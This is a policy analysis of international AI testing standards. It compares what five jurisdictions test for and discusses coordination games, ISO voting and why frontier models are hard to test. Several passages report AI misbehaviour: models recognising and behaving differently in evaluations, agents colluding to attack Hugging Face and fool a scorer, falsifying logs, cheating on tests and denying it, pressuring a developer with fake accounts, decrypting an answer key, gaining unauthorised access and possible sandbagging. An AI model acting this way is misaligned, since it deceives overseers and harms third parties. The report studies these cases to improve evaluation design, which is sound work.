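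Roberts and Ziosi caution that their case study is not meant to represent every area of AI governance. The difficulties with adoption, participation and speed mostly come from how standards bodies work, so they probably apply to biological tests too. The difficulty with values probably applies less, because governments disagree about what a fair outcome is, but hardly any would want amateurs to be able to make dangerous viruses. A problem specific to biological tests is that a committee open to 45 countries can't safely discuss the most dangerous questions.

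### What five jurisdictions test for

The United States, the EU, the UK, Singapore and China differ more in which dangers their rules require anyone to test for than in which dangers worry them.

| Rule or programme | Main dangers covered | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Hacking | Voluntary for developers |
| California's SB 53 | Biological and similar weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Law |
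| EU Code of Practice | Biological and similar weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| AISI's tests in the UK | Hacking, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control | Agreement with developers |
| Singapore's joint tests in the Network | Harmful requests, leaks of sensitive information, fraud | Voluntary |
| Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Political content, discrimination, violations of rights | Supports official registration of AI services |
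| TC260's frameworks of 2025 and 2026 | Biological and similar weapons, hacking, loss of control, social and political risks | Guidance |

The EU's four dangers are also the core of a sample safety framework for developers by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But under the Code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), each company sets and justifies its own measurable threshold for how much of each risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the Code with different thresholds, so even the EU's members have agreed on which harms matter but not on how much risk to accept.

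Singapore also works on more extreme dangers, but so far only as a subject for research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes methods for assessing loss of control, but it does not require developers to run any such test.

China has the most detailed official test, which mainly covers content. The national standard took effect in November 2025 and applies to generative AI services for the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services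 such as medicine. The list does not mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, though the items on terrorism and national security might cover some dangerous answers.

Under the standard's reference method, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The first two groups therefore make up 850 of the 1,130 questions the quotas require, or about 75%. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software checks the answers to another such sample. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

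The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

Requiring an overall pass rate of 90% would be a poor way to test whether a model gives dangerous answers about biological weapons. If a provider added 50 questions on the subject to a bank of 2,000, a model that answered all 50 dangerously and the rest acceptably would still pass 97.6% of the bank. Averaging makes sense when each bad answer does a little harm, but not when a single answer could contribute to a disaster. A Chinese draft standard for classifying AI applications avoids this problem by using the strictest applicable standard to determine an application's overall security level, according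 to China Briefing.

Catastrophic risks appear mainly in TC260's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 framework added warnings that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also recommended "circuit breakers" for AI systems that escape control. But Sheehan and Singer note that control over political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

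TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning of models that deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities, and of agents that launch cyberattacks on their own. It also counts other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off chips and software. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, the document includes all the catastrophic risks discussed in the American debate, together with threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare".

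The framework is not law, but that may matter less in China than elsewhere. In the Chinese television report *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

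The Chinese testing scheme most like Western ones comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Chen, Chen and colleagues applied it to seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, hacking, deception and self-replication, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). They could not rule out that most of the models tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, much as the Frontier Model Forum recommends for models that cross its biological threshold. Northland could therefore cite Chinese or American experts to support releasing the model with extra safeguards.

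### Are catastrophic risks easier to agree on?

Many people who want international AI rules hope that governments can agree on a few catastrophic risks even if they never agree on political content or fairness. This hope depends on four premises:

1. Very different governments already name the same few dangers.
2. Each government would suffer if one of these dangers became real, whoever built the model.
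3. Testers can recognise a dangerous result without first agreeing about politics or justice.
4. Governments can agree on tests for these dangers and leave everything else aside.

There is fairly good evidence that governments name the same dangers. The GCSP article finds four in policies around the world: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. According to The Standard, Tse thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Those priorities matter a great deal for testing. For example, Chinese guidance names biological weapons, but a provider can pass every test in China's national standard without asking its model any questions about them.

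The idea that everyone would suffer is most convincing for biological weapons, because an epidemic can spread to the country that built the model. It is weaker for hacking, because governments hack one another and may want their own models to be good at it. They share an interest only in keeping this ability from criminals and terrorists. The Standard reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister described advanced American models as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, which reflects a fear of a rival as well as of hacking.

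Biological tests also need less prior agreement about values. Instructions for growing a virus work equally well in Beijing and Washington. But two countries may mark the same political answer in opposite ways, and moving the threshold can't resolve that disagreement. An accurate criticism of Communist Party rule could earn full marks in an American test of honesty. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a Chinese draft standard for training data, the translators explain that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring such criticism.

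Fairness is an intermediate case, since many governments oppose discrimination but define it differently. Manipulation is partly political, even though it often appears on lists of catastrophic risks. Governments have to agree which kinds of persuasion are harmful before they can test for manipulation.

It is uncertain whether governments can leave everything else aside. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, and TC260 covers bioterrorism, ideology and export controls in the same series of documents. If China insisted on the whole list, few Western governments would accept it. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven areas include neither ideology nor export controls, so Chinese experts can separate these subjects when they want to. The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, weaker for hacking, and weakest for manipulation.

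A serious objection is that governments may identify the same danger and still disagree about how much of it to accept, as Northland and Southland do. There isn't even an agreed threshold for "catastrophic" harm. California's SB 53 sets it at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic (2026) recommends a similar definition in its proposal for AI regulation, while OpenAI's framework covers only harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that seriously injured 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's definition but not under OpenAI's.

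The objection shows that a common list of dangers is not enough, but governments could still agree on an upper limit on the risk they accept. Northland accepts a 0.2% chance of an attack and Southland 0.02%, so both would forbid a model with a 1% chance. They could make 0.2% the most that either may accept, and Southland could keep its stricter rule. This limit would not change either country's decisions at first, but it would make it harder for Northland to relax its rule later under pressure from developers.

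Nobody can measure these probabilities reliably, so the limit would have to be set on something testers can observe. For example, it could forbid the release of any model that helps untrained volunteers grow a harmless stand-in virus.

A similar view came out of a workshop that Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held in December 2024 with more than 20 specialists from over six countries. In their summary, the organisers call perceptions of AI risk around the world "fundamentally compatible" and suggest setting red lines for catastrophic risks internationally while national governments handle risk assessment and reporting. They also warn that formal testing standards may be premature. The summary does not commit the participants or their governments to these positions.

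### One test, different reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people who disagree about fundamental principles still agree on what to do. People may support a law to protect an endangered species for religious reasons, because the species might be useful in medicine, or for the sake of the animals, without having to settle which reason is best. Governments did the reverse in the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing on a general principle but not on how to apply it.

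Governments could agree on a shared biological test for different reasons. The American government might support it for national security and the EU for public health. Sheehan and Singer suggest that Chinese leaders fear AI that escapes human control partly because it would also escape the Communist Party's control. Few other governments share that reason, but it could lead China to run the same tests.

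*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "ethical interoperability" for cooperation across different moral frameworks. In one method it describes, developers disclose how a system works, and each institution then judges it by its own principles. The report, which the Chinese AI company SenseTime funded, covers self-driving cars, education and data flows rather than weapons. It also warns that countries can agree on words such as "privacy" and "security" and still interpret them differently. Agreeing on a specific test reduces this risk because the questions and marking rules leave less room for interpretation.

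Northland and Southland could agree to use the same 100 questions and to publish both scores, 64 with incomplete answers marked wrong and 79 with them marked right. They could also agree that any score above 70 leads to a second, larger test and a call between the two regulators. These steps require little, so each government could accept them for its own reasons. A joint rule on release would be much harder to agree on, since a wrong decision could do serious harm and each government would want a reason to accept the other's limit.

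The agreement would come under strain once the test became outdated. Suppose every new model scores 95 a year later. Northland adopted the test because it feared amateurs, so it wants to replace the questions with a laboratory study of untrained volunteers. Southland feared trained terrorists and wants harder questions about designing viruses. They have no agreed basis for choosing because they never discussed which attackers the test was for. Sunstein was writing mainly about courts, where a judge has the authority to decide the next case even if nobody agrees on a theory, but no international body has that authority over AI tests.

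The two governments could reduce this problem by writing down what the test measures, for instance whether a model helps untrained people grow a known virus. They would need to agree on that description, but not on why the danger matters or how much risk to accept. When the questions became too easy, both governments would know what the new ones had to measure.

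## Why frontier models are hard to test by a fixed standard

Northland and Southland could write down exactly what their virus test measures and still fail to keep it useful. Somebody has to write harder questions before every new model scores 95, keep those questions out of training data, and make sure models answer them as they would in real use. Britain's hacking tests in 2026 illustrate how difficult this has become.

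### Tests wear out before committees finish

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on the first try. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

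ISO standards usually take 18 to 36 months to develop, so a committee that began turning The Last Ones into a standard test in April 2026 would publish it between October 2027 and April 2029. Two models had already solved the harder range by December 2026.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that models can reliably complete, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, tasks would become about 14 times longer in 18 months and 200 times longer in 36 months, compared with about 5 and 23 times at the older rate. If a committee started with a one-hour task and published after 18 months, the earliest it could, models at the faster rate would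 already manage 14-hour tasks. These rates may not last, but the newest models have so far exceeded both.

Progress outside hacking has been similarly fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index tests usefulness rather than danger, and scores can still rise. But a regulator who had set a threshold of 20% in 2025, hoping for several years' warning, would have had about one year.

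The speed of AI progress mostly makes it hard for countries to use identical tests, because they all have to adopt the same tasks before those tasks stop being useful. Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful longer. On Irregular's main suite, GPT-6 Astra solved the easy challenges more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved anything at the "Elite" level. A standard could define such levels and let a body that works faster than the standard-setters add harder tasks. If testers ran the new tasks alongside the old ones for a while, they could still compare new scores with earlier ones.

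Old tests also remain useful for open-weight models, which trail the leading closed ones. In 2026 AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so the extra time that old tests stay useful is getting shorter.

Antivirus testing has much the same problem, since new malicious programs appear every day, so testers collect fresh samples for each round but keep the method constant.

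### When a model recognises the test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI's December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The post presents this as one of several signs that AI agents are getting harder to oversee.

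A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, so Anthropic also looks for signs inside the model that the suspicion affected a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A regulator most needs to know how much safer, if at all, these choices made the model look. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether they had this effect or how large it was.

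Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. Every safe model passes the regulator's test, and an unsafe model that doesn't suspect it is being tested passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe drops to about 5%. But suppose an unsafe model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those runs. It will pass 97% of the time, so a pass lowers the regulator's estimate only from 20% to 19.5%. This is the worst case, but the regulator can't rule it out without knowing how suspicion changes behaviour.

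Running the same test everywhere doesn't make the results more reliable, because a scenario that everyone uses is easier for models to recognise. Ten institutes could get the same reassuring score, and a country deciding whether to accept a foreign pass still wouldn't know what the pass meant. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both later found that newer models behaved better, but even these organisations, which are closest to the evidence, disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

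Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

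Tests of ability have a related weakness. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice. The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic computer systems behind them, but does not rely on this alone.

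Testers could also report results separately for runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. But if the model showed suspicion in 96% of runs, only about 40 out of 1,000 would be left, and a model can suspect a test without showing it.

A frontier model can learn to recognise tests, and may behave differently during them, without anyone intending it. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers deliberately programmed to detect laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. European rules now include emissions tests on public roads, and the equivalent for AI would be monitoring models in ordinary use.

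### Agents that interfere with the evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack was mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions, and METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

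Faulty test items contributed to the problem. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given ExploitGym tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

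Smaller-scale cheating is common. AISI gave five models 475 test runs each and found cheating in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% by GPT-5.4, with the other three in between. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that these are minimum figures, because AISI's automatic monitor may have missed cases. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's cheating runs had received undeserved credit, its score would have been 14 points too high. Two institutes running the same test could report scores that far apart just because only one caught the cheating.

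Testers can't rely on models to admit cheating. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when questioned, models identified their cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks training has a large influence, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

An agent that interferes with its own test makes uniform scores harder to get, but it does more harm to compatibility, because a regulator who accepts a foreign result relies on the test logs. An agent that can edit its logs can mislead everyone who reads them later, so the logs have to be stored where the agent can't reach them.

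After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was able to resume most of its work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given agents internet access because real attackers have it, so the tighter controls make its tests safer but less realistic. Scores from before and after these changes may not be comparable.

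METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI models, which its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

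An AI agent can tamper with its own test. People have tampered with tests of many other products, and athletes have swapped urine samples, but in those cases an inspector can look for a person with a motive.

### Questions that testers cannot share

Publishing a test lets other countries repeat it, but leaked answers can inflate scores. Suppose a model can answer half of any 100 questions on a subject without having seen them. If 30 of the questions have leaked and it remembers all the answers, it will score 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 instead of 50.

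A model with internet access can also look for the test's answer key during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a public test of how well models find obscure information online. It inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the key. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first recorded case of its kind.

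Keeping the questions private prevents most leaks, but then other countries can't check them. For ordinary subjects, a tester can release old questions after replacing them, as exam boards do. Testers can't do this with questions about weapons, because a detailed marking scheme for a question on making a nerve agent would be close to a recipe and would stay dangerous after the test ended.

Governments classify some of this material. American law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, so an American institute could not send realistic questions on the subject to most other members of the Network. Britain can receive some of this information under a 1958 defence agreement. Countries can therefore most easily share tests of school mathematics, which matter least for safety.

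Secrecy limits technical uniformity on tests of weapons-related abilities to a small circle of allies. Compatibility is still possible if a country will trust a score without seeing the questions, but rivals are unlikely to do so. According to UK AISI, the Network's members and companies discussed how to be open about methods without helping others reproduce dangerous abilities, but did not settle how much to share.

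The most practical remedy so far is for allied institutes to test together. AISI and the American institute jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Outside such partnerships, a tester could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret questions before a test, without revealing their content. An inspector with security clearance could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the questions.

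### Few testers get in, and on different terms

A tester needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model before release, whereas anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. The tester also needs the developer's help to test the model without safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy. Most of the models in the Network's joint exercises were open models that any member could download.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows why the length of testers' access matters. A CAISI team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers could not use them. After further work, the team combined the flaws with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time. If its access had ended sooner, the team might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

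Outside investigators can face limits even when a company cooperates, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that, while editing, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI's openness. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is more critical, noting that the investigation covered only one week of a two-month episode.

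Access also depends on the country. An institute that has neither the EU AI Office's legal powers nor agreements like those of the American and British institutes can test only the public product, with its safeguards on. If it reports a lower score than AISI, both results may be correct but describe different things. Unequal access therefore prevents technical uniformity, and it weakens compatibility because most countries can't repeat a test to check its result.

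Placing outside testers inside companies would help. The blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of this. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. To converge, countries also need common minimum terms on which version testers receive, how long they have it, whether the safeguards are off, and who can edit the report.

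Medicines regulators have a stronger position than AI safety testers because they don't depend on a company's goodwill for access to its data. A company must submit its trial data before it can sell a new drug, and each national regulator can refuse approval if the data are inadequate.

### A tested model does not stay the same

A test result applies to one version of a model with particular tools and settings. Developers often update a model after testing, sometimes without changing its name. When AISI tested a later checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude Mythos Preview, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

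The first comparison is weak evidence by itself. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower results make it more likely that the improvement is real.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but the later model needed well under half the time and money. Help Net Security reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A regulator who looked only at the success rate would miss that the later model would let an attacker attempt more than twice as many networks for the same money.

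Adding tools can change a test result even if the model stays the same. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that agents with search or the ability to run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Customers can connect such tools after release, so the developer may not know which combinations are in use.

Updates are mainly a problem for mutual recognition, because a country that has promised to accept a foreign certificate may rely on a test of a model that nobody uses any more. AISI already tests systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing throughout a system's life.

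Neither defines which changes are large enough to require a new test. A rule could list them in advance, such as further training above a set amount, a new kind of tool, or weaker safeguards. American regulators do something similar for medical devices that contain software. They can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, and then only changes outside the plan need a new review. This works best when the manufacturer can predict what an update will do, which AI developers often can't.

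### Are formal testing standards premature?

Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation made an early case for waiting to set a standard in the summary of their December 2024 workshop. They argued that methods for identifying and measuring AI risks were still developing, and that people would learn more by letting different approaches grow than by choosing one too soon. They suggested that countries jointly build open sets of tests in the meantime.

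Events since then support this view for test tasks. An ISO project started on the day of the workshop would have published a standard between June 2026 and December 2027. Its drafters would have had to choose the hacking tasks long before any model could finish The Last Ones. An outdated test is also hard to remove once a law refers to the standard containing it, and developers can cite a pass on it as proof of safety.

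The usual reply is that a standard does not have to contain test tasks. It can cover how testers plan and record their work, what they report, and what skills and equipment they need. The Network's guidance already has rules on planning and logs. In December 2025, its members also agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Both the rules and the agreement still applied after GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy.

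The events of 2026 would have affected some parts of a standard much more than others.

| What a standard might have fixed in early 2026 | What happened by December |
|---|---|
| The hacking tasks | Models beat AISI's hardest range in every completed run |
| A computing limit for each attempt | Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens |
| Security rules for the test set-up | Several incidents led testers to tighten their controls |
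| The contents of a report | Testers had reason to add a field on whether the model suspected a test |

Procedures also become outdated, though more slowly. By July, AISI had found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A rule requiring testers to look for cheating there would have seemed sensible at the start of the year. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A standard would last longer if it required testers to be able to determine what an agent did and left the technique to separate guidance.

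Testers' competence is probably the most urgent subject for a standard. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. An inspector could have checked the network connection without judging which hacking tasks are best. But AISI, one of the most experienced testers, had an incident of its own, so accreditation would reduce such failures, not end them.

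More seriously, a tester can follow every procedure and still learn little. If a model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, the result will be uninformative, however well the tester reports it. Process standards let other countries see how a tester reached a score, but researchers still have to establish what the score predicts.

This difficulty is a reason to keep the standards modest rather than wait for the research. The workshop's organisers wanted countries to learn from a variety of approaches, which requires testers to record their work in comparable ways. ISO could begin with a short list of facts that every report must contain, since the list is likely to remain useful for longer than the three years it may take to publish. The Network could add new fields as testers discover new problems. Its members have not yet agreed on how flexible a report template should be,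 but they could adopt a fixed core with room for additions before settling that.

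## What governments can agree on by negotiation and shared technical work

Governments that adopted a common list of facts for test reports would have little reason to abandon it. A promise to test every new model for a month before release would be harder to keep, because a government would gain if its own companies tested for a day while foreign companies tested for the full month. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, treat these as different problems.

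### Agreements that enforce themselves and agreements that don't

Suppose Northland and Southland each have their own report format. With a single format, each regulator could easily read the other's reports, but each country would rather keep its own format and have the other rewrite its software. The table shows what each country gains on an arbitrary scale, with Northland's figure first.

| | Southland uses Northland's format | Southland uses Southland's format |
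|---|---|---|
| Northland uses Northland's format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Northland uses Southland's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game. Once both countries use Northland's format, Southland gets 2 and would get nothing by returning to its own, while Northland would lose even more by switching. Neither therefore has a reason to break the agreement, and the same would be true if they had agreed on Southland's format. The difficulty is agreeing on which format to use. If the countries choose without talking and neither has a reason to give way first, the mathematical solution is for each to choose its own format 60% of the time. Their formats then differ 52% of the time, and each gains 1.2 on average, less than it would get by adopting the other's format. Tossing a coin to pick a shared format would give each an average of 2.5.

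The promise to test for a month is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Southland tests for a month | Southland tests for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Northland tests for a month | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Northland tests for a day | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Southland tests for a month, Northland's payoff is 3 if it also tests for a month and 4 if it tests for a day, because its companies then reach the market first. If Southland tests for a day, Northland gets 1 by testing for a month and 2 by testing for a day. Northland does better by testing for a day in both cases, and Southland can reason the same way, so both end up with 2. Both would have got 3 if they had each tested for a month. A promise to do so does not, by itself, change these payoffs.

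Verification can change these payoffs. Suppose inspectors detect a broken promise with probability q, and the other country responds with a penalty that lowers the violator's payoff by c, for example by keeping the violator's models off the market. Breaking the promise then yields 4 − qc on average and keeping it yields 3, so a country does better by keeping it if qc is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations. If they can't tell how long a foreign company tested, q is zero and no penalty is large enough.

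Definitions, report formats and software for reading logs are mostly coordination problems. Thresholds, the length of testing and the effort spent on elicitation are mostly dilemmas, since a government can help its own companies by being lenient with them. Some issues, such as reporting AI incidents to other governments, involve both. Governments first have to agree on categories, which is a coordination problem. Each then has to report its own companies' failures promptly, which is a dilemma because those companies may lose customers.

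The figures also depend on how much harm a poorly tested model could do. If Northland believed that such a model could start an epidemic at home, it would test for a month whatever Southland did. It would still want an agreement, because Southland's model could start the same epidemic.

### Whose agreement matters

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest internal markets largely decide whether a global standard works, because companies will follow their rules to keep selling there. Drezner called these governments great powers and counted the United States and the EU among them. China now belongs with them. In his theory, a global standard's success depends on how much the great powers disagree with each other and with other countries.

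| | Other countries mostly agree with the great powers | Other countries mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Common standard | Club standard, which the great powers write in a small group and press on the rest |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards, each with its own allies | Sham standard, which governments sign but do not enforce |

The prospects for a common standard in AI testing depend on the issue. A common standard is plausible for defining a success rate or reporting a margin of error, because the great powers have similar interests there. They disagree about whether governments should require developers to pass a test before release, so rival standards or a sham standard are more likely on that issue. The EU regulates developers of general-purpose models by law, while American federal policy rejects mandatory licensing.

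The theory fits frontier AI imperfectly. Britain has a much smaller market than any of the great powers, but its institute tests the leading American models and has influenced how others test. It owes this position to its expertise and to the companies' cooperation, which they could withdraw.

### The Network's move from safety to measurement

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, during the AI research conference NeurIPS, and removed "safety" from the group's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

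Britain had already changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. The Network's new name describes a narrower task that doesn't include judging how much risk to accept. The change moved the members towards issues on which they would keep agreements without outside enforcement, but it left the Network without a clear mandate to negotiate thresholds.

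The members also have different reasons for taking part. The British government presents the Network as a way to build public trust so that more people adopt AI. According to NIST, the American institute takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members with such different aims can still agree on how to keep a log, but the American aim makes it hard to imagine China joining.

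The Network's institutes communicate with each other but are not bound by a treaty, so each adopts what it finds useful. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on and questions they had left open. Individual institutes then wrote about some of the open questions. France's institute, for example, wrote about what to do when time and expertise are short. According to AISI's summary, it advises first asking what decision a test will inform, then running a light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

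NIST notes that the early consensus reflected much of the American institute's work, including its draft guidelines. This is unsurprising in a coordination game. When all members want a common text and only one has a usable draft, that draft is the obvious choice, even for those who would have written it differently. The same method would do little to make members keep a promise to test for a month, because the Network has no inspectors and no penalties.

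### How ISO and IEC reach a decision

ISO and IEC choose one text through a more formal process. Each country has one national body, which has one vote on a draft. The EU has no vote, but its member countries do. Members propose the standards, and the two organisations do not set the agenda themselves.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for this process, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to work on it. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and national bodies comment on it until the committee's leaders judge that it has consensus. Consensus means general agreement, which need not be unanimous, with no sustained opposition on important points from any important group.

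A full standard then goes to a vote of all the national bodies. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The count excludes abstentions and votes against that give no technical reason. A technical specification, such as the one Singapore has proposed for testing generative AI, needs only the two-thirds majority.

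If all 45 participating countries in SC 42 voted for or against and nobody else voted, it would take 12 opponents to block a full standard and 16 to block a technical specification. Neither the United States nor China can block either kind of document alone. Voting decides which document becomes the international standard but does not enforce it, so a country that votes against a standard can carry on with its own tests even if the standard passes.

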